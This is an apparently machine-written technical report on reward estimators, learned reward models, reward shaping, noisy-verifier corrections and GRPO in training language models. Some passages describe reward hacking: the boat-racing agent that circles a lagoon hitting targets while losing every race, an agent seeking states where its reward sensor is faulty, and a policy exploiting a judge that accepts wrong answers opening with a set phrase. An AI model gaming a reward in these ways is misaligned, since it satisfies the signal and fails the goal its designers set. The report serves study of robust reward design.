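# Reward Estimators, Reward Models and Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning from Human or Learned Feedback

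## What a reward signal does and three ways to build one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the program receives after an action. In a board game, the rules determine the reward, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In most other settings, somebody has to build it, which is hard. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a well-scrambled egg. Sensors that could measure success give noisy readings. A simple success-or-failure reward can come so rarely that the program learns almost nothing from it.

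Researchers build a reward signal in one of three ways, depending on the problem. If a reward exists but observations of it are noisy or incomplete, they estimate it. If nobody can write the reward down, they fit one to people's preferences between behaviours. If a sound reward exists but the algorithm learns from it too slowly, they add hints to it, which is called shaping. In every case, the algorithm maximises the number it receives, called the *reward signal*. The *true reward* is the quantity the designers want maximised, whether or not anyone can observe it. Training raises the signal, but whether the true reward also rises depends on how the designers built the signal.

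### States, actions and returns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature. The *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". A policy can also be random, giving each action a probability.

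Some invented numbers help with the rest. Suppose the room warms by 2°F in each step with the heater on and cools by 2°F in each step with it off, that the reward depends on the temperature reached, and that the room starts at 66°F. The *return* is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Under the rule above, the room's temperature goes to 68, then alternates between 70 and 68 forever, and the reward is 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Without discounting, the sum would be infinite.

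The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, so V(66) = 10. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. If the thermostat starts with "off", the room drops to 64, climbs back to 66, and then reaches 68. The first two steps bring no reward, so Q(66, off) = 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Suppose an untrained thermostat tosses a coin for its first move and follows the rule afterwards. Its value at 66 is 9.05, the average of 10 for "on" and 8.1 for "off", so "on" has an advantage of +0.95 and "off" has an advantage of −0.95.

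This arrangement is called a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so how the room reached 66 is irrelevant. An *optimal policy* has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's.

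### From reward to behaviour

Most of the methods that matter for language models improve a policy by *policy gradients*. The policy has adjustable parameters θ (in a neural network, its weights), and the algorithm moves them in the direction that raises the expected return J:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. The size of the advantage sets how far they move, and its sign sets whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. A positive advantage makes an action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so the coin-tossing thermostat becomes more likely to choose "on". E is an average over the policy's behaviour, which the algorithm approximates by running the policy and recording what happens.

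The formula uses the advantage instead of the raw return because returns vary a lot from one run to the next. Subtracting a *baseline*, which is any number that depends only on the state, reduces that variance. Lambert explains that this does not change the average update, because the ∇ log π terms average to zero over the policy's own actions.

The update computes every advantage from the reward signal, not the true reward. If the sensor behind the signal reads three degrees high, the same update will just as efficiently train a thermostat that holds the room around 67 degrees.

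### Language models and the group-relative advantage

Training a language model fits the same scheme, a little awkwardly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats the prompt as the starting state and each next token, a word or piece of a word, as an action. The next state is the prompt plus everything written so far, so the transitions involve no chance. With the usual outcome-level reward, every step earns zero except the last, which earns a score for the complete response. Liu's course notes, *Reward Learning*, call this a decision process in a "degenerate but useful" sense, and point out that a single final score doesn't show which of several hundred tokens earned it.

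Training a language model differs from the thermostat in other ways too. The next prompt comes from a dataset and doesn't depend on the model's response. Implementations usually set γ = 1, and many treat the whole response as one action. The number of possible states is also enormous (N^H for a vocabulary of size N and responses of H tokens), so any learned score has to handle text unlike anything in its training data.

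*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard set-up for training on human feedback, which uses an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The language model is the policy, a second learned component called the value function estimates the baseline, and the reward combines a learned preference score with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that the value function takes a lot of memory and compute because it is about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to train to be accurate at every earlier token when only the last token is scored.

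The paper's substitute is GRPO, group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, each response gets a score r, and the group supplies its own baseline:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Every token in response i receives the same advantage Aᵢ.

Take four answers to a maths problem, one right and three wrong, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25, so the right answer sits 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. For the standard deviation, *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) divides the summed squares by G, which gives √(0.75 / 4) ≈ 0.433. The right answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. (Dividing by G − 1 instead would give 1.5 and −0.5.)

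Each answer's advantage depends on all four rewards. Suppose the marking program mistakenly accepts one of the wrong answers, so that the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean and standard deviation are then both 0.5, so the two accepted answers get an advantage of +1 and the two rejected ones get −1. The wrongly accepted answer has risen from −0.58 to +1, the correct answer's advantage has fallen by about two fifths, and the other two wrong answers have dropped from −0.58 to −1. But adding 10 to all four rewards, or multiplying them all by 5, changes none of the advantages.

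If all the answers in a group get the same score, every deviation from the mean is zero and the group provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore trains only on groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, and in a group of that size a lone right answer gets an advantage of about 7.9 with the division and 0.98 without it. The division therefore gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) notes that the estimate is proportional to an unbiased policy gradient only without the division. Lambert sees a drawback to dropping it, because the model may learn the most from a problem that only one sample solves.

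### Three constructions

All of this assumes the scores already exist. Methods for producing them differ first in what their builders have to start with.

A **reward estimator** approximates a true reward from noisy or indirect evidence. *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from simulated robotics, where the agent receives a corrupted version of the environment's true reward. Random noise is added to the reward, a random number replaces it, or it is missing at random. The researchers train a network to predict the received reward from the state, then use the prediction instead of the received reward when they update the value function. Averaging over many visits cancels noise that is zero on average, but it doesn't correct a sensor that always reads high. The evidence can also be more indirect.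 For a maths question with no answer key, the answer that most of a model's own samples agree on can serve as a guess at the right one.

A **reward model** is trained on preferences and outputs a score, which serves as the objective. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent in a simulator or an Atari game and asked which clip they preferred. The researchers fitted a network to give preferred clips higher scores and trained the agent on the network's output. To fit the network, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference. Each task required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

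The benchmark tasks in that study had a true reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to grade the result. For the backflip they had no reward function to grade against, so they could only judge by watching. The method is meant for tasks of this second kind, where results are harder to assess. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the learned function is a surrogate, and that its users tacitly assume it has the same optimal policy as the true reward. This is a strong assumption to make about a network trained to predict which of two clips a person will prefer. Rewards are "optimized, not just predicted", as Liu puts it, and optimizing a policy for high scores may lead it to exactly the behavior the network scores least reliably.

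**Reward shaping** adds a bonus, based on some advice, to an existing reward. For example, the thermostat in a room at 40°F gets no reward for thirteen steps even if it heats constantly, and a random policy will take far longer to reach its first reward. A designer who knows that a cold room needs heat can add a bonus for running the heater. But a careless bonus can change the task. If the bonus is 3 points for every step with the heater on, heating forever earns 3 per step. Holding the room at the target earns 1 per step plus the bonus on every other step, which averages 2.5, so the best policy is now to overheat the room. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed that a bonus equal to a difference in "potential" between one state and the next never changes which policy is best.

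| Construction | Is a true reward ever observed? | What the new part does | Guarantee on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward estimator | Yes, but corrupted, incomplete or through indirect evidence | Replaces the noisy or missing reward | Less noise in the signal, and no bias if the assumptions about the noise hold |
| Reward model | No, only preferences | Replaces the environment's reward altogether | None in general for the trained policy; researchers can test how well the model predicts new comparisons |
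| Reward shaping | Yes, and the designers accept it as correct | Adds to the existing reward | The same optimal policies, if the added term has the potential-based form |

An estimator's guarantee concerns the quality of the reward signal, while a shaping guarantee concerns the policy. A shaping guarantee is only as good as the original reward, because potential-based advice added to a bad reward preserves that reward's optimal policies.

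### Loose names

Authors do not always follow these definitions, so the names alone are often misleading. Christiano and colleagues call their network a "reward function estimate" and a "reward predictor", although it is clearly a reward model. They also suggest that human feedback might provide a "better-shaped reward" than the environment does, meaning one that is easier to learn from, though they do not add a term to the environment's reward. Romoff and colleagues write that their estimator can be viewed as a "shaping mechanism", though it replaces the received reward rather than adding to it. Pan and colleagues use "reward modeling" broadly enough to include fixed rules that check an answer and scores that a model gives itself.

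The guarantee for potential-based shaping does not cover the penalty for drifting from the reference model, because that penalty is meant to change which policy is best. The penalty is the most common source of confusion. Liu calls it a "reward shaping term", and Lambert uses "shaped reward" for the score and the penalty together.

In this report, a *reward estimator* is a rule or learned function that approximates a true reward that is noisy, missing or hidden. A *reward model* is a learned function, usually fitted to preferences, whose score is the training objective. *Reward shaping* means adding a term to an existing reward to make learning faster. A *verifier* is a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong. The first two categories can overlap. For example, a network trained to predict whether a maths answer is correct approximates a hidden true reward, and it is also a reward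 model if a policy trains directly on its score. Anyone with an answer key can measure how often this network is wrong, but such a check is seldom possible for a score fitted to preferences.

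## Estimating a reward that is observed through noise

Noise in an observed reward can cause variance, where readings scatter around the true value, or bias, where they are wrong on average. Averaging readings reduces the variance but not the bias, and the standard correction for bias increases the variance.

### Averaging the readings

The reward-predicting network of Romoff and colleagues, written R̂, learns by minimising the squared error between its prediction and the reward received:

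L = E[(rₜ − R̂(sₜ))²]

The value function then learns from the target R̂(sₜ) + γV(sₜ₊₁) instead of the usual rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁). Predicting the average reward for a state minimizes the squared error, so the network works like a running average that also pools readings from similar states.

The variance argument is easiest to follow when the agent keeps a separate record for every transition. With N independent readings of the same transition, R̂ is their mean, and the mean has 1/N of the variance of a single reading. The target also contains the value of the next state, though, so the covariance between the two terms matters. The result in the paper rearranges to:

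var[target with R̂] − var[target with r] = −(1 − 1/N) × (var[r] + 2 cov[r, γV(sₜ₊₁)])

Averaging therefore helps whenever the last bracket is positive. This condition holds if the reward depends only on the state and action, because the covariance is then zero. Romoff and colleagues expect the covariance to be positive in most other cases. The exception is a task where high rewards tend to lead to poor states, as when a robot earns a high reward for lunging and then falls over. The two terms then partly offset each other, and averaging one of them removes some of the offset.

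The main experiments used four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator (Hopper, Walker2d, Reacher and HalfCheetah). The researchers trained each one with PPO for a million steps on each of ten random seeds. They compared the estimator with the better of two baselines: ordinary PPO, and PPO with a value network that predicts the reward as a side task. The score is the estimator's gain over that baseline, as a percentage of the difference in performance between the baseline and a random policy.

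With Gaussian noise added to the reward, the average gain rose from 29% at a standard deviation of 0.1 to 176% at 0.4. When 40% of the rewards were replaced with random numbers between −1 and 1, the average gain was 557%. Most of that average comes from HalfCheetah, which gained 2,044%. The other three tasks gained 110%, 35% and 40%, or 62% on average. These percentages become very large when the baseline has barely improved on a random policy, because the denominator is then close to zero.

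The raw scores from the Atari games in the same paper are easier to interpret. In Breakout without noise, a standard algorithm scored 252 and the estimator scored 271. With noise of standard deviation 0.4, the standard algorithm's score fell to 7, while the estimator still scored 210. In Pong at the same noise level, every method scored about −20, roughly what a random policy gets.

With clean rewards, the estimator lowered performance by about 8% on average across the four MuJoCo tasks and did worse than the baseline on every one. This makes sense, because it replaced exact rewards with imperfect predictions. The network also needs the right inputs: some of the MuJoCo tasks penalize high torque, and a network given only the state may be unable to predict that penalty. When rewards were missing at random, the average gain was close to zero with 60% or 80% of them missing, and reached 105%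 only with 95% missing.

None of the three kinds of noise in these experiments changes the ranking of policies. Noise with a mean of zero doesn't change the average reward. Replacing a fraction ε of the rewards with zero, or with random numbers centred on zero, multiplies every policy's average by 1 − ε. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, point out that the regression needs noise that doesn't change the optimal policy, for example because the average observed reward is a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant.

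### Inverting the errors

Some noise does change the optimal policy. Suppose a cooking robot earns 0 for a ruined dish, 1 for a mediocre one and 2 for a good one, but the sensor reads 60% of good dishes as ruined. A good dish then has an average reading of 0.8, below the mediocre dish's 1, so the robot learns to cook mediocre food. Even a perfect regression would only recover the 0.8. If the designers know the error rate, they can correct for it by counting every reading of 2 as a 5. A good dish produces that reading 40% of the time, so its average is 2 again.

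Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, generalise this correction. They describe the errors with a confusion matrix C, which gives the probability that each true reward produces each possible reading. They then replace each reading with a *surrogate reward*, chosen so that the surrogates average out to the true reward. This gives one linear equation per reward level, R = C·R̂, where R contains the true rewards and R̂ the surrogates. The solution is R̂ = C⁻¹R.

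With only two levels, r₊ and r₋, the solution is short enough to write out. Let e₊ be the probability that a true r₊ reads as r₋, and e₋ the probability of the opposite error:

After a reading of r₊: r̂ = ((1 − e₋)r₊ − e₊r₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

After a reading of r₋: r̂ = ((1 − e₊)r₋ − e₋r₊) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

If the rewards are +1 and −1 and the sensor errs 20% of the time in each direction, the surrogates are +1.67 and −1.67. When the true reward is +1, the average surrogate is then 0.8 × 1.67 − 0.2 × 1.67 = 1, which matches the true reward. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the Q-function directly, converges to the optimal values when it trains on surrogates from a known matrix.

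The price is variance, since the surrogates are more extreme than the readings they replace. In the ±1 example, the readings of a true +1 have a variance of 0.64 and the surrogates have a variance of 1.78. If the sensor errs 45% of the time in each direction, the surrogates are ±10 and the variance is 99. Wang and colleagues prove that the surrogate's variance is never below that of the true reward. For two levels, its upper bound is

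Var(r̂) ≤ 4R²ₘₐₓ / (1 − e₊ − e₋)²

where Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward. Their bound on the number of samples needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)². That is about 2.8 at 20% error and 100 at 45%.

Both bounds go to infinity as the sum of the two error rates approaches one. No formula could avoid this, because when e₊ + e₋ = 1 the sensor is equally likely to read r₊ whichever reward is true, so its readings contain no information. Above one, the readings become informative again but are inverted, and the formula corrects this if it has the correct rates. For less extreme cases, the researchers suggest a weighted mix of the raw reading and the surrogate, which accepts some bias in return for less variance.

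The matrix is usually unknown, so it has to be estimated from the readings. For each state and action, Wang and colleagues collect all the readings so far, treat the most common one as the true reward, and count how often the others occur. If a move has produced seventy readings of 1 and thirty of 0, its true reward is probably 1 and the estimate of e₊ is 0.3.

This only works if the true reward for that move is always the same. A slot machine that pays out 70% of the time, read by a perfect sensor, could also produce seventy 1s and thirty 0s. If the true rewards are random, we can't distinguish that randomness from sensor noise, however much data we collect.

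The counting rule also requires many visits to the same state. For CartPole, a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the researchers divided the states into 80 boxes. Atari screens hardly ever repeat, so they treated neighbouring frames as one state. When the sensor errs more than half the time, the most common reading is wrong. Yet at a noise level of 0.7, Q-learning with an estimated matrix still scored 172 out of 200 on CartPole, against 57 without correction, which is hard to reconcile with the counting rule.

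On five Atari games, estimated matrices raised PPO's average score by 85% at a noise level of 0.1 and by 81% at 0.3, but the results varied widely between games. At 0.3, the score rose from 920 to 4,094 in Carnival but fell from 409 to 262 in Seaquest. With the true matrix, the Seaquest score rose to 728, so the estimated matrix probably caused the drop.

Wang and colleagues also tested simple averaging on CartPole, in the style of Romoff and colleagues. Averaging alone generally failed to reach the best policy. CartPole pays +1 for every step until the pole falls, and the noise turns some of these rewards into −1. Once more than half are flipped, the average reward per step is negative, and the agent maximizes its noisy reward by dropping the pole as soon as possible. Correcting the bias and then averaging the surrogate rewards often worked better than correction alone, as one would hope,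 since averaging removes the variance that the correction adds.

Chen and colleagues use a single network that doesn't have to be given a confusion matrix and that shares information between similar states. They divide the range of rewards into bands and train the network to predict how likely the observed reward is to fall in each band, given the state, action and next state. The estimator treats the most likely band as the true one and shifts the observed reward into it. A more general version also works out how many bands to use. Their methods scored best, or within 5% of the best, in 44 of 48 test settings, while the strongest rival did so in 11. The methods still rely on the most common observed reward being the right one.

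### When nothing can be guaranteed

The confusion matrix has the same error rates in every state. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) consider errors that depend on the agent's state. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and always shows the maximum reward, 1. A regression's prediction for the shower and the most common reading there will both be 1, however many readings the robot takes.

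"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem about *regret*, the amount of true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for the same environment. If the true reward and the corruption could be anything, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible environment with another in which a state's true reward is 1 − r instead of r. The corruption also differs between the two, so that the observed rewards are identical. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in, so it behaves the same way in both. Over t steps, its total true rewards in the two environments add up to t.

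Suppose a robot always observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and these readings are either correct or reversed. A robot that spends 100 steps in the shower earns 100 if they are correct and 0 if they are reversed. A robot that divides those steps equally between the two rooms earns 50 in either case, for a regret of 50, and no policy can guarantee a smaller regret. More data won't help, because the robot observes the same rewards in both cases.

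Every estimator therefore requires an assumption about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues suggest assuming that some states are definitely safe, such as a lab where the designers have checked the sensor, and that only a limited number of other states are corrupt. Their own examples violate another assumption they consider, that the observed reward is never far from the true reward. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

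Wang and colleagues see no conflict between the theorem and their own guarantee, because they assume that random errors follow a fixed matrix. That assumption is reasonable for a sensor with random faults, but much worse when the agent can learn where the errors are and go there.

### Correcting a verifier's verdicts

Training language models on maths problems raises a similar difficulty, because verifiers make mistakes. A rule-based checker may reject 12/36 when the answer key has 1/3. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) cites an analysis in which more than 38% of the responses that such a checker rejected were correct. Language models used as judges often make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. According to figures in the same paper, some accept between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that open with "Let's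 solve this problem step by step".

The verifier's *false positive rate* ρ₀ is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its *false negative rate* ρ₁ is the share of right answers it rejects. Let R* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let R̃ be the verdict. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability 1 − ρ₁ and a wrong one with probability ρ₀, so the average verdict is

E[R̃ | R*] = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)R* + ρ₀

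The *backward correction* solves this equation for R*, with the actual verdict in place of the average:

R̂ = (R̃ − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

This is the two-level formula of Wang and colleagues with rewards of 1 and 0. The denominator is the verifier's Youden index. For a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, an accepted answer gets 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.286 and a rejected one gets −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.143. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 for a right answer and 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0 for a wrong one.

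Like any inversion, the backward correction amplifies noise when its denominator is small. It also requires both error rates. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a *forward correction*, which requires only the false negative rate ρ₁ and involves no division. It multiplies each response's ∇ log π term in the policy gradient by ρ₁ if the verifier accepts the response and by ρ₁ − 1 if it rejects it.

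With ρ₁ = 0.2, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one. So on average the update makes wrong answers less likely, which makes right answers more likely because the probabilities of all the answers must add up to one. The expected update is 0.7 times the gradient that a perfect verifier would give.

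### Why group normalisation cancels the correction

In GRPO, shifting or rescaling all the rewards in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, which can cancel the effect of the backward correction. In the earlier group with verdicts 1, 1, 0, 0, the advantages were +1, +1, −1, −1. After the correction, the rewards are 1.286, 1.286, −0.143 and −0.143. Their mean is 0.571 and their standard deviation is 0.714, so the advantages are again +1, +1, −1, −1.

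This happens with any correction of the form u = aR̃ + b with a positive a, which mathematicians call an affine correction:

(u − mean(u)) / std(u) = a(R̃ − mean(R̃)) / (a · std(R̃)) = (R̃ − mean(R̃)) / std(R̃)

Subtracting the mean removes b, and dividing by the standard deviation removes a. A verdict has only two possible values, so replacing them with any two other numbers is an affine change. The choice of numbers therefore has no effect after normalization, as long as an accepted answer still scores higher than a rejected one. The forward weight is R̃ − (1 − ρ₁), so subtracting the mean is enough to cancel the constant 1 − ρ₁.

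Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the normalisation. For the backward correction, they subtract the average corrected reward of the *other* responses in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. For the forward correction, they don't subtract a group average.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, found the same cancellation and also worked out what the noise does to an uncorrected update. If the algorithm subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the expected gradient is 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ times the clean one. With the division, the factor is

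(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × σ / σ̃

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ that of the verdicts. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, this comes to 0.70 for a question the model solves half the time and 0.45 for one it solves 5% of the time. Their remedy keeps the division but replaces σ̃ with an estimate of σ, which they get by subtracting the variance due to the verifier's errors.

Under this noise model, errors shrink the expected update for each question without changing its direction. The penalty for drifting from the reference model does not shrink, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the policy therefore settles at a lower accuracy. Since the errors only rescale the expected update, a higher learning rate and a weaker penalty might achieve much of what a correction achieves. Cai and colleagues accept that a constant factor can be absorbed in this way, and that adding a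 constant to the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

This suggests that the exact value of ρ₁ should hardly matter for the forward correction, which only adds a constant to the verdict. Their robustness test is consistent with this. With a true false negative rate of 0.2, accuracy stayed nearly flat when they gave the algorithm values from 0.1 to 0.3. The backward correction was more sensitive and got worse when they overestimated the error rates.

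### Results with real verifiers

To estimate the false negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues send a random tenth of the rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model that acts as a second verifier. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and TinyV overturns 10 of the 60 rejections it reviews. This suggests that about 100 of the 600 rejections were wrong, so the estimate of ρ₁ is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2. The calculation assumes that TinyV's reversals are correct and that the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer.

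They trained four models and tested them on six maths benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved in a single attempt. "Appeals" means TinyV's reversals changed the reward, but the gradient was not corrected.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
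| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction improved modestly on the plain checker for every model, by 1.4 to 2.4 points. With eight attempts per problem, however, it scored slightly below the plain checker for Llama (26.8 against 27.7) and the smaller Qwen model (42.4 against 42.6). Appeals without a correction did worse than the plain checker for three of the four models, so overturning some wrongful rejections was not enough on its own. The language-model judge did worse than the plain checker in every case and left Llama below its starting score.

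Cai and colleagues also ran a test that violated the assumption of constant error rates. They simulated a verifier that rejected 5% of right answers in standard formats but 45% of those in riskier ones, such as decimals or answers without the required box. It accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% before training and 17.6% after training on the uncorrected verdicts. It averaged 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

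These gaps are much larger than those with real verifiers, and shrinkage alone doesn't easily explain them. Even in the riskier formats, the simulated verifier accepted 55% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so right answers still earned a higher uncorrected reward on average. The corrected runs also normalised rewards differently from the uncorrected one, so some of the improvement may come from that change and not from correcting for the error rates. An uncorrected run with the same fixed scale would help separate the two effects, but the main comparisons don't include one.

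The test was also fairly mild, because no particular kind of wrong answer was rewarded more than the others. Suppose instead that a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers overall but 60% of those that open with a certain phrase. With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, the backward correction gives a wrong answer with that phrase an average reward of (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.71, so the model can get most of the reward for a right answer just by using the phrase. Cai and colleagues show that the remaining bias depends on the covariance between the verifier's errors and the direction of the update. When superficial features of a response predict the verdict, they recommend a better verifier or error rates that vary with the response.

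El Mansouri and colleagues directly measured the error rates of learned reward models after converting their scores into accept-or-reject verdicts. They set aside a fifth of the training questions, for which they had correct answers, and changed the numbers in half of those answers to make them wrong. One maths model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2% of the wrong answers and rejected 39% of the right ones. Another, trained by the RLHFlow project, accepted 22% of the wrong answers and rejected 32% of the right ones. A reward model for code accepted 53% of the wrong programs and rejected 23% of the right ones, so its two error rates sum to 0.76. A policy in training may well make subtler mistakes than an altered number, so the measured false positive rates could be lower than the rates during training.

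They then trained small language models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The correction helped most for Llama-3.2-1B with AceMath's verdicts, raising accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. The other three combinations gained between 2.3 and 4.5 points. On code, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

A run with standard GRPO gives some idea of how much these numbers vary by chance. The researchers applied the backward correction and then divided by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards, which by their argument is the same as no correction. With the RLHFlow model's verdicts, accuracy was 72.8%, against 76.5% for the uncorrected run. They take the drop as evidence that the variance adjustment is necessary, but if the two algorithms are equivalent, the 3.7-point gap is more likely to be variation between runs. A gain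 of two or three points from a single comparison is then weak evidence.

With simulated noise, a correction can recover little when the verifier is nearly uninformative. At a false positive rate of 0.4 and a false negative rate of 0.5, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 48.4% to 56.3%, still far below the 74.3% the model reached with clean rewards. The correction divides by 0.1 in this case, so it amplifies the noise along with the signal.

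### Where the error rates come from

All of these estimators assume that a true reward exists and that someone knows, or can find out, how the observed rewards differ from it. Romoff and colleagues assume that the errors do not change the ranking of policies. Wang and colleagues estimate the error rates from repeated observations of a reward that never changes. Cai and colleagues estimate them using a second verifier, and El Mansouri and colleagues use an answer key for part of the data. Even with 747 right and 747 wrong answers, El Mansouri and colleagues' guarantee allows an error of up to 23.5% in the size of the correction for the RLHFlow model. Without an answer key or a second verifier, a single verdict on each answer is not enough to estimate the rates.

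## Estimating a reward from the model's own answers

When a language model answers the same question many times, agreement among its answers is evidence about which one is right, even if nobody marks them. Correct solutions to a maths problem all end in the same answer, while incorrect ones can end in many different answers. Test-time reinforcement learning bases its reward on this agreement. It is a reward estimator because each answer is either right or wrong, although the method isn't told which.

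### Voting for the right answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a benchmark, without its answer key, and then tested them on the same questions. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 responses, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most common answer becomes the *pseudo-label*, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it.
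3. A response earns 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the 64 responses.
5. On the next pass, the updated model answers the question again and a new vote sets the pseudo-label.

The researchers made 80 passes over AIME 2024 (30 hard competition problems), 30 over a set of easier AMC problems and 10 over the 500 problems of MATH-500. They also used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table gives the percentage of correct responses before and after training.

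| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (non-thinking mode) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | not reported |

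Most of these gains are large. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as fast as it did when the researchers trained it on the same questions with the answer key.

Two scores fell. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse on GPQA, where it had started only four points above random guessing. With four options, wrong answers can't scatter much, so a vote is less informative, though Llama gained 3.3 points from a similar start. Mistral-Nemo's score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.8% to zero. The test used 16 responses per problem, 480 in all, so 0.8% is about four correct responses, and a vote will rarely pick an answer that uncommon.

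Zuo and colleagues expect the method to fail when a model knows too little about the task. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, and it gained 45 points on the easiest problems but only 17 on the hardest. Some of their runs also failed because of unsuitable settings, such as the sampling temperature or batch size.

### When the majority is wrong

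Early in training on AIME 2024, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Even when the majority answer, which serves as the pseudo-label, is wrong, any other wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0. This happened often because the untrained model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up just 16.6% of the total.

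The model answered correctly only about 13% of the time, so giving every response a reward of 0 would be correct about 87% of the time and would teach the model nothing. Which answers receive a reward of 1 therefore matters much more than the 92% overall accuracy.

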